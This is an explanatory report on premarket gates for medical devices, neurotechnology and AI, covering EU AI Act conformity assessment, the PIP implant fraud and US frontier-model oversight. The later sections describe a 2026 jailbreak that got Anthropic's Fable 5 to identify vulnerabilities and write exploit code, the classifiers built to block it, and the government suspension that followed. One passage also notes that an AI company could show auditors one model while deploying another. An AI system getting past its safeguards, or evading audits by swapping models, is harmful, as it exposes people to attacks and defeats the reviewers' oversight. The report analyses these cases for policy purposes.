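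In Chile, even medical devices need authorisation only if the health ministry has named their type by decree. By the end of 2025 it had named ten types, including condoms and surgical gloves, according to Chambers' *Healthcare* (2026). When the Supreme Court wanted the state to examine a headband, companies could sell pacemakers without prior authorisation. A decree published in March in the Diario Oficial (2026) added 39 categories, including pacemakers and cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve. Makers of both will need authorisation from March 2028.

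EEG headsets are not among the new categories. Parliament would probably have to pass a new law to bring in a meditation headset, because the decrees rest on a law that covers products intended to diagnose, prevent or treat disease. A bill to turn the constitutional protection of brain activity into detailed rules has passed the Senate, and a committee of the Chamber of Deputies was still hearing experts on it in April 2026.

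### What a file could show about mental privacy

If a legislature required headset makers to submit evidence about mental privacy, a reviewer could test several of their claims in a laboratory. Claims about data flows are the easiest to test. The reviewer can record everything the headset and its app transmit, then compare this with the maker's account of what data it collects and who receives it. The maker may have to supply a special version of the app, because encryption would otherwise hide the contents of the transmissions.

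A claim that the headset processes brain signals on the device is testable too. A tester can disconnect the equipment from the internet and check whether the meditation score still appears, then reconnect it and look for stored recordings being sent to the company. The result holds only for the version tested, since an update could start sending recordings. A traffic test also cannot show what a company does with data on its own servers, which would require inspecting its systems and contracts.

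Reviewers can test the accuracy of a headset's inferences if the maker says exactly what it detects. If a headset is meant to warn an employer when a driver is drowsy, testers could compare its warnings with an independent measure of drowsiness, using drivers whose data the maker had not used to develop the software. Suppose the headset catches 90 per cent of drowsy periods and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of alert ones. If drivers are drowsy in 50 of 1,000 periods, it correctly flags 45 of those and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. About two-thirds of its warnings are wrong, and a maker that reported only "90 per cent accuracy" would leave out that figure, which matters most to a driver facing discipline.

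Better accuracy does not solve the privacy problem and can make it worse. An alert driver may lose a shift because a cap is inaccurate, but with an accurate cap the employer learns about a sleep disorder the driver wanted to keep private. A file therefore has to show who receives an inference as well as how often it is right.

No test can establish what people will later be able to infer from recordings that a company keeps. A recording may contain much more than current software can extract, and the company can analyse it again in ten years with a better decoder. *Governing neuro-AI*, a September 2026 statement by the European Commission's Ethics Advice Mechanism, warns that systems combining AI with neurotechnology could infer hidden mental states, though it adds that many of these abilities are still unevenly developed. If testers tried a hundred existing decoders on a set of recordings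 and none detected depression, the rule of three would not give them a limit on the future risk, because it assumes that later trials resemble earlier ones, and a new decoder might detect what those hundred could not.

Anonymisation has the same weakness. An independent team can try to match anonymous recordings with new ones from the same people, but if the team fails, it has shown only that its methods did not work.

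A maker can get around part of this difficulty by changing what it promises. It can provide good evidence that its headset calculates a score and then discards the signal, which would leave no recording to analyse later. It cannot prove that nobody will ever learn anything sensitive from stored recordings. Discarding the signal means losing data the company could use to improve its product, which matters because decoding algorithms need so much data. The scores would also remain, and years of daily concentration scores might reveal an illness. Stanford Law School points out that even Chile has not settled how the law should treat scores and profiles derived from brain activity.

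### Should headsets that only record face a gate?

The Regulatory Horizons Council wants the UK to regulate every device that alters neural activity as a medical device, but would leave headsets that only record it to general law. This would go further than Annex XVI by including devices that act on nerves outside the brain. The council also asked the UK's data protection regulator to publish guidance on brain data, and asked the government to consider a special legal category for it.

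The council's division between devices that record brain activity and devices that alter it fits what a submission can demonstrate. A trial can show whether a current causes headaches, but harm from a recording depends largely on what people do with it after the sale. Neurofeedback fits the division less well, because a headset that only records can still help users change their own brain activity. The council also found that no British regulator or department explicitly oversees non-medical neurotechnology, so it would leave these headsets to laws that no particular body is responsible for applying to them.

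UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It concentrates on how people use the technology. It advises against non-therapeutic use on children, warns employers against using neurotechnology to monitor productivity, and calls for explicit consent. Some of this could shape a product before sale, but only if governments wrote it into law. The European Brain Council is preparing a voluntary seal for responsible neurotechnology in line with UNESCO's text, according to the International Brain Initiative's *EBC introduces the Seal of Responsible Neurotechnologies*, but companies can sell headsets without it.

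The European Commission's ethics advisers think rules for individual devices are too narrow, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026). They want governments to look at the whole system through which companies collect and combine brain data, then reuse it to build AI models. A reviewer who examined one headset at a time could approve ten products without noticing that all ten makers sold their recordings to the same buyer.

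Others think existing law is enough. Data protection and consumer law apply to a headset as they do to a phone, and the EU's AI Act already bans most systems that infer people's emotions at work or school. Stanford Law School cites commentators who argue that ordinary privacy law could have supported much of the result in Girardi's case. They are probably right about the deletion order, which was the only part of the judgment that required Emotiv to do anything.

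However, that order came more than sixteen months after the headset arrived, and it covered one customer. A system that waits for complaints also depends on users finding out what a company does with their recordings. This complaint came from a former senator who had helped to write the relevant part of the constitution, and few users have that background. A regulator that can start its own investigations would partly fix this without a gate. According to Chambers, Chile's new data protection law, fully in force from 1 December 2026, creates an agency that can investigate companies on its own initiative, give them binding instructions and fine them up to 4 per cent of annual turnover.

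## How does the EU's conformity assessment for AI differ from device approval?

The EU's AI Act requires companies to complete a conformity assessment, which checks a system against the Act's requirements, before selling a high-risk AI system in the EU. For most high-risk systems, including hiring tools, the company does the assessment itself, and authorities can investigate and intervene afterwards. An outside body has to agree only for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside review, such as brain implants. These rules start to apply in December 2027.

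### A hiring tool, step by step

A company that builds software to score job applications must first work out whether the tool is high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the AI Act, classifies AI as high-risk in two ways. One covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys. The other covers uses listed in Annex III, such as scoring job applicants. The list spans eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement.

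A company can claim an exemption for a listed system that performs only a narrow or preparatory task, such as converting CVs to a common format. The company must document its reasons and register the system, but no authority confirms the exemption before sale. Systems that profile people don't qualify, so the scoring tool remains high-risk. This is true even if a human recruiter makes the final decision, according to the Commission draft guidelines described in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*.

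The company must then identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Act gives no figure for "acceptable", so the company must choose and defend one. Before sale, it must also test the tool against metrics and thresholds it set in advance.

An overall accuracy figure can hide a serious fault. Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply, 100 of whom have career gaps because of illness. If the tool shortlists 40 of those 100 and 810 of the others, it has found 85 per cent of the qualified applicants overall but only 40 per cent of those who had been ill. The European Commission's *Annex IV*, which lists what the technical documentation must contain, therefore requires accuracy figures both overall and for the specific groups on which the company intends the system to be used.

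The documentation must also explain what the tool optimises for, where its training data came from and how people labelled them. It must cover human oversight, cybersecurity, foreseeable unintended outcomes and the plan for monitoring the tool after sale. The company must include all its test reports, dated and signed, which should include those with unfavourable results. Unlike an applicant to the FDA, the company does not have to list published research that counts against its product.

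The company then assesses its own tool under *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*. It verifies that its quality management system (its written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products) meets the Act's requirements. It also examines its own documentation to decide whether the tool complies, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation.

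If satisfied, the company signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the tool's compliance. It adds the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU rules, and registers itself and the tool in an EU database. The public entry describes the tool's purpose and basic logic but leaves out the test results. Nobody outside the company has to read the file before it starts selling the tool.

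The Act requires the developer to produce the evidence but not to persuade anyone with it before sale. The developer must keep the documentation for ten years and hand it over if an authority asks. Under Malgieri and Pasquale's licensing proposal, a public authority would read the justification before sale.

Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, criticise Annex VI for requiring only a one-time check of the quality system, with no later audits. They argue that this is inadequate for systems that keep learning or whose workings nobody can fully inspect, since a single inspection cannot show how such a system will behave in a year. The four work for Germany's accreditation body, which vets certifiers, so they know outside review well but also have some stake in expanding it. Their argument is still sound for a tool whose errors could drift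 as employers feed their decisions back into it.

The legislators relied on self-assessment because existing certifiers knew about product safety but had little experience with harms such as discrimination. The Commission can require outside review for hiring tools and the other self-assessed uses without a new act of Parliament. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the Commission must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether enough qualified assessors exist.

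### When an outside body has to agree

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Tools for hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The company |
| Biometric systems, if the company fully applies official standards | The company or a notified body, as the company chooses |
| Biometric systems, if standards are missing or the company does not fully apply them | A notified body |
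| AI in a brain implant | The notified body that reviews the implant |

The provider (the Act's term for the company responsible for a system) can choose any notified body designated for that type of system. But if a biometric system for police or immigration use needs outside assessment, the public authority that oversees products on the market assesses it instead.

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and may get full access to the training and test data where its task requires this. It can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the body, the body must run adequate tests itself. It can inspect the trained model and its parameters only when every other reasonable check has proved insufficient.

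The notified body must refuse a certificate and give detailed reasons if the system does not comply. If the fault lies in the training data, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. Annex VII sets no deadline after which a system may go on sale without an answer, so the system stays off the market until the body certifies it, as under premarket approval. After certification, the body carries out periodic audits and can test the system again.

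This is a full approval gate because the reviewer can refuse. It differs from American device approval mainly in who reviews the product and what they decide. The FDA decides whether a device's benefits justify its risks, while the AI assessor decides whether a system meets a list of requirements. A company selling an emotion detector does not have to prove that it benefits anyone. In the formula for the standard of proof, the assessor learns something about *p* and *L* but does not have to estimate *B*.

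### How a standard shifts the burden

The Act's requirements are broad. For instance, systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act doesn't specify how to measure it. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. The Commission asks private European standards organisations, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards, then reviews them.

Under *Article 40* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an AI system that follows a standard has a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements the standard covers, if the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who have to show that the system does not conform.

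Suppose an authority suspects that the hiring tool is unfair to people with career gaps. If the company tested for bias with its own method, it has to show that the method satisfied the Act. If it followed a harmonised standard on bias, the authority has to show that the tool breaks the law anyway. When the evidence is inconclusive, the company loses in the first case and the authority loses in the second.

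Such a shift makes sense if the standard is demanding, because following it is then good evidence of compliance. The standard also saves each company from inventing its own tests. But a weak standard would protect inadequate products, and its writers are not legislators. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure that the organisations writing the AI standards are more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

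The standards are also late. The Commission moved the deadline from April 2025 to August 2026, according to a presentation from the Council of the EU. To speed things up, CEN and CENELEC decided that a standard could skip its final formal vote if the public consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that comments from the consultation would then wait for the next version. Companies could therefore claim the presumption of conformity using a standard with a fault that a critic had already pointed out.

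So far only one of the ten areas on the Commission's list has a standard that carries the presumption of conformity. EN 18286, on quality management systems, gained this status on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that it covers Article 17, which requires such systems. The presumption therefore applies only to a company's procedures, not to whether its product is accurate or biased.

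The standards for the product itself are less advanced. CEN and CENELEC sent out a draft on risk management for consultation in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). The cybersecurity draft went out the same month, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* lists its planned publication date as January 2027. Even after publication, following the cybersecurity standard will not give a presumption of conformity until the Commission has reviewed it and published the reference.

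### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them while the standards were unfinished and many national authorities were not yet in place. It did so through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Parliament passed the regulation by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

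The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as implants.

Systems already on sale before the deadline are exempt from the rules unless their makers significantly change the design. The Omnibus clarifies that this exemption applies to a type and model, so a company that has lawfully sold one copy before the deadline can go on selling identical ones. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The American drug and device reforms similarly exempted older products. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and then leave its design alone, even if a better one is available.

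### An implant that decodes movement

Under European device law, class III includes an implant that records brain signals and uses AI to work out how a paralysed person wants to move a robotic arm. The national authority must explicitly authorise a clinical trial of the implant before it starts, whereas in the United States a trial can go ahead if the regulator doesn't respond. The maker then applies for certification to a notified body of its choice.

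The notified body reviews the clinical evidence and sends its assessment to a panel of experts appointed by the Commission. The panel can give an opinion on whether the evidence is good enough. The notified body may depart from this opinion but must justify doing so.

From August 2028, the AI Act will add requirements for the decoder. The Act applies if the decoder is itself a medical device or is a safety component, meaning a part that prevents harm or whose failure would endanger people. The Omnibus excludes AI that only assists users or improves performance, unless a malfunction could endanger health or safety. The Act covers this decoder because an error could swing the arm into the user's face.

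The maker prepares one set of technical documentation for both laws, according to the European Commission's *Article 11*. The notified body that reviews the implant also checks the AI requirements, so the maker does not need a second certifier. Bodies designated under device law can check both for now, but they have to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

The AI rules would focus the review on different evidence. Suppose the maker trained its decoder on 20 people with spinal injuries but also wants to sell the implant to people with ALS. The notified body would have to check whether the data adequately represent ALS patients, whose signals may change as the disease progresses. It could demand more tests or run its own. The maker would also have to show that someone can supervise the arm and stop it. If the user cannot press a button, the stop control might have to respond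 to eye movements or be within a carer's reach.

A decoder may also keep adjusting itself to its user. If the maker describes these adjustments in the original file, they do not count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment.

| | FDA premarket approval | EU device law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The FDA, a public agency | A notified body, after an expert panel has had the chance to comment | The same notified body |
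| Standard | Reasonable assurance that the implant is safe and effective | The implant works as intended and its benefits to patients outweigh its risks | The decoder meets requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Clinical evidence | Valid scientific evidence, normally including a pivotal trial | A clinical evaluation, almost always including a clinical investigation for a new implant | No separate trial, but test results that cover the groups who will use it |
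| What the public sees | The approval order and a detailed summary of the evidence | A summary of safety and clinical performance, partly written for patients | No separate summary of the evidence |
| How long it lasts | Until the FDA withdraws it | Up to five years, then renewal | Up to five years, then renewal |

The American and European device regimes are closer now than they were when Grennan and Town compared stents. European law now calls for clinical evidence of benefit for nearly every new implant. The biggest remaining difference is that an American maker must convince one public agency, while a European maker can choose its reviewer.

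The AI rules overlap with device law, which already requires risk management, a quality system and monitoring after sale. The Omnibus requires the Commission to address this overlap by 2 August 2027 through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission may limit an AI requirement where product law gives equal or better protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. It could plausibly limit the risk management requirement. Device law covers whether training data represent future patients in much less detail, so the AI requirement for representative data will probably remain.

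Machinery got a broader exemption, with AI requirements moving into machinery law. According to an analysis published by Mondaq in May 2026, medical device makers will probably have to follow both the AI Act and device law. The pending reform of device law would bring AI-specific requirements into that law and make it the main regime, according to the same analysis.

Linking AI rules to product law can also leave gaps. AI in a product is high-risk only if the product needs outside assessment, and EU law exempts most custom-made medical devices from that assessment. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that guides treatment, where a mistake could kill a patient. Because the maker needs no outside assessor, the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply either. Custom-made class III implants do need outside review, so this gap would not exempt our implant.

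### An EEG headset that reads emotions

An EEG headset that tells its owner at home whether they are anxious or content has no medical purpose and applies no current, so it falls outside both ordinary device law and Annex XVI.

The European Commission's *AI Act* covers software that infers emotions, listing emotion recognition as a high-risk use and banning it at work and school except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, which very likely includes EEG recordings because they capture a physiological characteristic.

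From December 2027, a notified body would therefore have to certify the headset if the relevant harmonised standards do not yet exist. Once they do, a maker that fully applies them may assess its own headset instead. Publishing the standards would give such a maker a presumption of conformity and remove the only mandatory outside review of its headset.

Neither route requires a clinical trial. A reviewer could ask how the maker knows that its test subjects were anxious and whether the headset works equally well on older people, but the Act does not require the maker to show that using the headset benefits people.

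The emotion recognition category is also narrow. The Act's recitals treat tiredness as a physical state, so a cap that detects drowsy drivers would not count. It could still be high-risk if employers use it to monitor and evaluate their drivers, but its maker would then carry out the assessment itself, even though the cap's readings could lead to a driver losing their job. A headset that labels a hobbyist as "content" would need an outside certificate.

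### The PIP scandal and private certifiers

European device law had relied on notified bodies for years before a fraud exposed how little some of them checked. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants certified by TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. For much of the 2000s, PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its file. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusually many ruptures. About 300,000 women worldwide, possibly more, had received PIP implants.

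TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit, so PIP could hide the industrial gel before the auditors arrived. The auditors did not examine the company's business records or have the implants tested. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the old device rules gave notified bodies no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, though they had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply. A Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

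PIP deceived its reviewer, and it would also have deceived a public agency that read only the file. But the FDA inspected PIP's factory in 2000, when the company was trying to keep its saline-filled implants on the American market. The agency found serious manufacturing failures and sent a warning letter, and the implants did not win approval. This shows the value of factory inspections, although it does not prove that the FDA would have caught the later fraud, which involved a different product, PIP's silicone implants.

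Another weakness of private certification is that the maker chooses and pays the certifier. American companies also pay fees to the FDA, but they can't switch to a more lenient agency. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant modelled on dangerous ones that had been recalled, and found a Slovak notified body willing to certify it. A maker needs only one lenient certifier, though this case doesn't show how common leniency was.

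The EU tightened supervision in 2013, when teams from the Commission and other member states began to help vet notified bodies. The later Medical Devices Regulation also requires notified bodies to make surprise visits to manufacturers at least once every five years and to test samples, and it has the expert panels examine the evidence for the riskiest implants. Fewer notified bodies qualified under the new rules, and certification slowed. In 2023 the EU gave many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply because it feared shortages.

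The AI Act applies only some of these lessons. A provider must declare that it hasn't filed the same application with another notified body, which makes it harder to apply to several at once. Annex VII requires periodic audits but does not mention surprise visits. An AI company could do what PIP did by showing the auditors one model and running another for customers. The auditors may test a certified system again, which could expose the swap if they test the version customers use.

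### General-purpose models

Under the AI Act, a developer can release a general-purpose model in the EU without a certificate or anyone's approval, even if the model is among the most capable in the world. If another company builds a hiring tool on the model, only the tool must go through the high-risk procedure.

Developers must still keep technical documentation, including a description of the tasks they intend the model to perform, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*. It also describes the model's design, training data and computing power. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request this documentation. Developers must also give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.

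The Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke harmful outputs, reduce the risks found, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents.

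A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Developers that sign it agree to give the AI Office a general safety framework and a report on each model, normally by the time of release. In the framework, they must identify who in the company oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks each systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Signing the code helps a developer demonstrate compliance but does not create a presumption of compliance, as following a harmonised standard would.

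The model report may contain much of what an approval file would, but the developer can release the model without the AI Office accepting the report, so in the terms used for other gates this is notification. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict or recall a model. Those powers are a serious threat to a company that runs its model on its own servers, but a recall achieves much less once a developer has published the weights.

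## What gates have been used or proposed for frontier AI?

Like the EU, the United States lets developers release frontier models without approval. But in June 2026 the US government forced one of the world's most capable models off the market three days after its release, and its maker, Anthropic, had to satisfy the Commerce Department before bringing it back. No statute or published rule set out what the company had to show. Several bills in Congress would codify such rules. China has had a mandatory gate for public chatbots since 2023.

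### A voluntary review with unpublished rules

The US government has tested frontier models since 2024 under voluntary agreements with AI companies. The early agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave officials access to major new models before and after release but did not make the results public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

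By then some models could find and exploit serious software flaws without human help, and an administration that had resisted AI regulation changed course. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which told officials to design a voluntary review. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified benchmark of the model's hacking abilities. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

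The order explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, so it creates voluntary testing, the second weakest kind of control in the earlier table of gates. The testing is also narrow, because the benchmark would not cover a model that was bad at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen.

Officials considered a 90-day window before settling on 30 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026). The article predicted that companies might feel obliged to take part because refusing could bring national security scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service worried instead that major developers would stay out, or that 30 days would be too short to find the risks.

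The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that it would not disclose the contents. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the text under freedom of information law and sued on 1 September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The government then gave Protect Democracy 132 pages of records, but the AI researcher Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all of the substance blacked out. No fuller version appears to have been released since.

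Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) alleges that developers were already putting new frontier models through the secret review while the group waited for its answer. Officials have also told the Commerce Department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises.

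At the end of September the administration added a voluntary accord, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promises to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the process. At a meeting on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year, and said their board committees would aim to review compliance by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The accord doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). An auditor who finds a fault reports it to the company's board, and the company still decides whether to release the model.

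### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government's strongest intervention so far came ten days after the executive order, before the framework existed. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had heavy safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

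On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this an escalation in the American use of export controls.

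The letter gave no specific reason, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Amazon had sent the administration a report about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and the White House feared that China would gain access to the model's abilities (RANE, *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry*, 2026). The government held that the jailbreak gave Fable the hacking abilities of Mythos, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

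Anthropic disputed this. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, and the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't settle the matter. But anyone with the Amazon report and access to the older models could check Anthropic's claim.

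The company also argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop, because no developer can yet make a model that resists every such attack.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a set of American organisations use Mythos again. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the talks in a letter to the company. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

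Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often and passes them to an older model. After Fable returned, some users complained that it had become worse.

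Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, which Reuters saw and DW described, listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic separately promised to give officials early access to models that are more advanced than existing ones in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for government testing.

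These terms look a lot like the conditions on the FDA's approval of Flow's headset. Lutnick even wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". But Anthropic had to negotiate, whereas a statute set out what the FDA would decide about Flow's headset and on what standard.

OpenAI went through a milder version in the same month. The White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners because of the model's advanced capabilities. OpenAI delayed the wider release, but said it did not believe this kind of process should become "the long-term default". Because the government had only made a request, OpenAI had no order to challenge in court.

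### What would have counted as safe enough?

The Cato Institute generally opposes approval regimes, but it considered this worse than an approval regime. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and argues that the FDA at least follows an established process and has to decide on technical grounds. Nobody outside the talks knew what had made these models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough.

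He is right that a standard is missing, and this matters because a company can assemble a file in advance only if it knows what the reviewer wants. Neuralink can read the FDA's guidance to find out how to test a battery or what to measure in an animal's brain. Anthropic could not have run the decisive test before 9 June, because it did not know which test that would be. Stern traced much of the extra delay for pioneering medical devices to the same kind of uncertainty.

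Londoño also concludes that companies which refuse the tests will probably face retaliation, but this fits the episode less well because Anthropic had not refused. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it spend thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. The suspension is better evidence that cooperating does not protect a company, which is arguably worse for a voluntary scheme because it removes one reason to volunteer.

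In the government's defence, an official who receives a credible report that a model's safeguards have failed may not have time to find out how badly. If each extra day could let a hostile state steal something that nobody can take back, it makes sense to stop first and investigate afterwards. That justifies a short suspension, but it doesn't explain why the order gave no reasons or didn't say what would end the suspension.

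Anthropic has proposed part of the missing standard. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak scores higher if it

- takes the user further beyond what existing tools can do,
- works for many kinds of attack,
- needs little skill to turn into an attack, and
- is easy to find.

According to Anthropic, the technique in Amazon's report would score low on the first two. A scale like this would give companies and officials something definite to argue about. But the companies subject to the scale are writing it, and it doesn't yet include a score at which a model should be taken off the market.

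### Bills that would write the rules down

Members of Congress and companies have proposed very different gates. The table compares four of them.

| | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | American AI Security Act (November 2026) | Anthropic's draft bill (autumn 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, with extra duties for developers that earn and spend the most | "Covered" models, under rules the Commerce Department would write | Very large models from developers with high AI revenue or research spending |
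| Evidence | Government tests, plus code, data, weights and design details on request | A published safety framework and model reports, annual audits, and outside assessment of the largest developers | Access to the model and information on training, safety tests and release plans | Test results, safety plans, public reports and outside reviews |
| Who can stop a model | The Energy Department, if the developer does not take part | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | The NSA, through its recommendations | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
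| Time limit | None specified | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | None reported |
| If officials do nothing | Unclear, since the ban depends on taking part and not on a result | The model can go on sale | The model can go on sale after the deadline | The model can go on sale |
| Appeal | None specified | A quick hearing, then the federal courts | None reported | The ordinary appeal from a judge's order |

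Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the first of these. Their bill would ban anyone from deploying a covered system without complying, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for violations. According to Congress.wiki's copy of the bill, a developer complies by joining the Energy Department's testing programme and handing over what it asks for. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes the duties in the same way. A developer could therefore comply even if its model did badly in the tests, although the ban and the penalty make the bill look like the strictest of the four. The bill specifies who must produce the evidence but sets no standard of proof.

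The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, does set a standard. A developer's safety measures are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, counting the probability and size of each. This test is close to the formula given earlier for the standard of proof. A licensed outside body would judge compliance for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

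However, that body could not block a release. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable, material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary would have to state the reasons for an order and the conditions for lifting it. Although developers produce the evidence, the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order at a hearing.

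The American AI Security Act, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have the NSA check AI models for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release.

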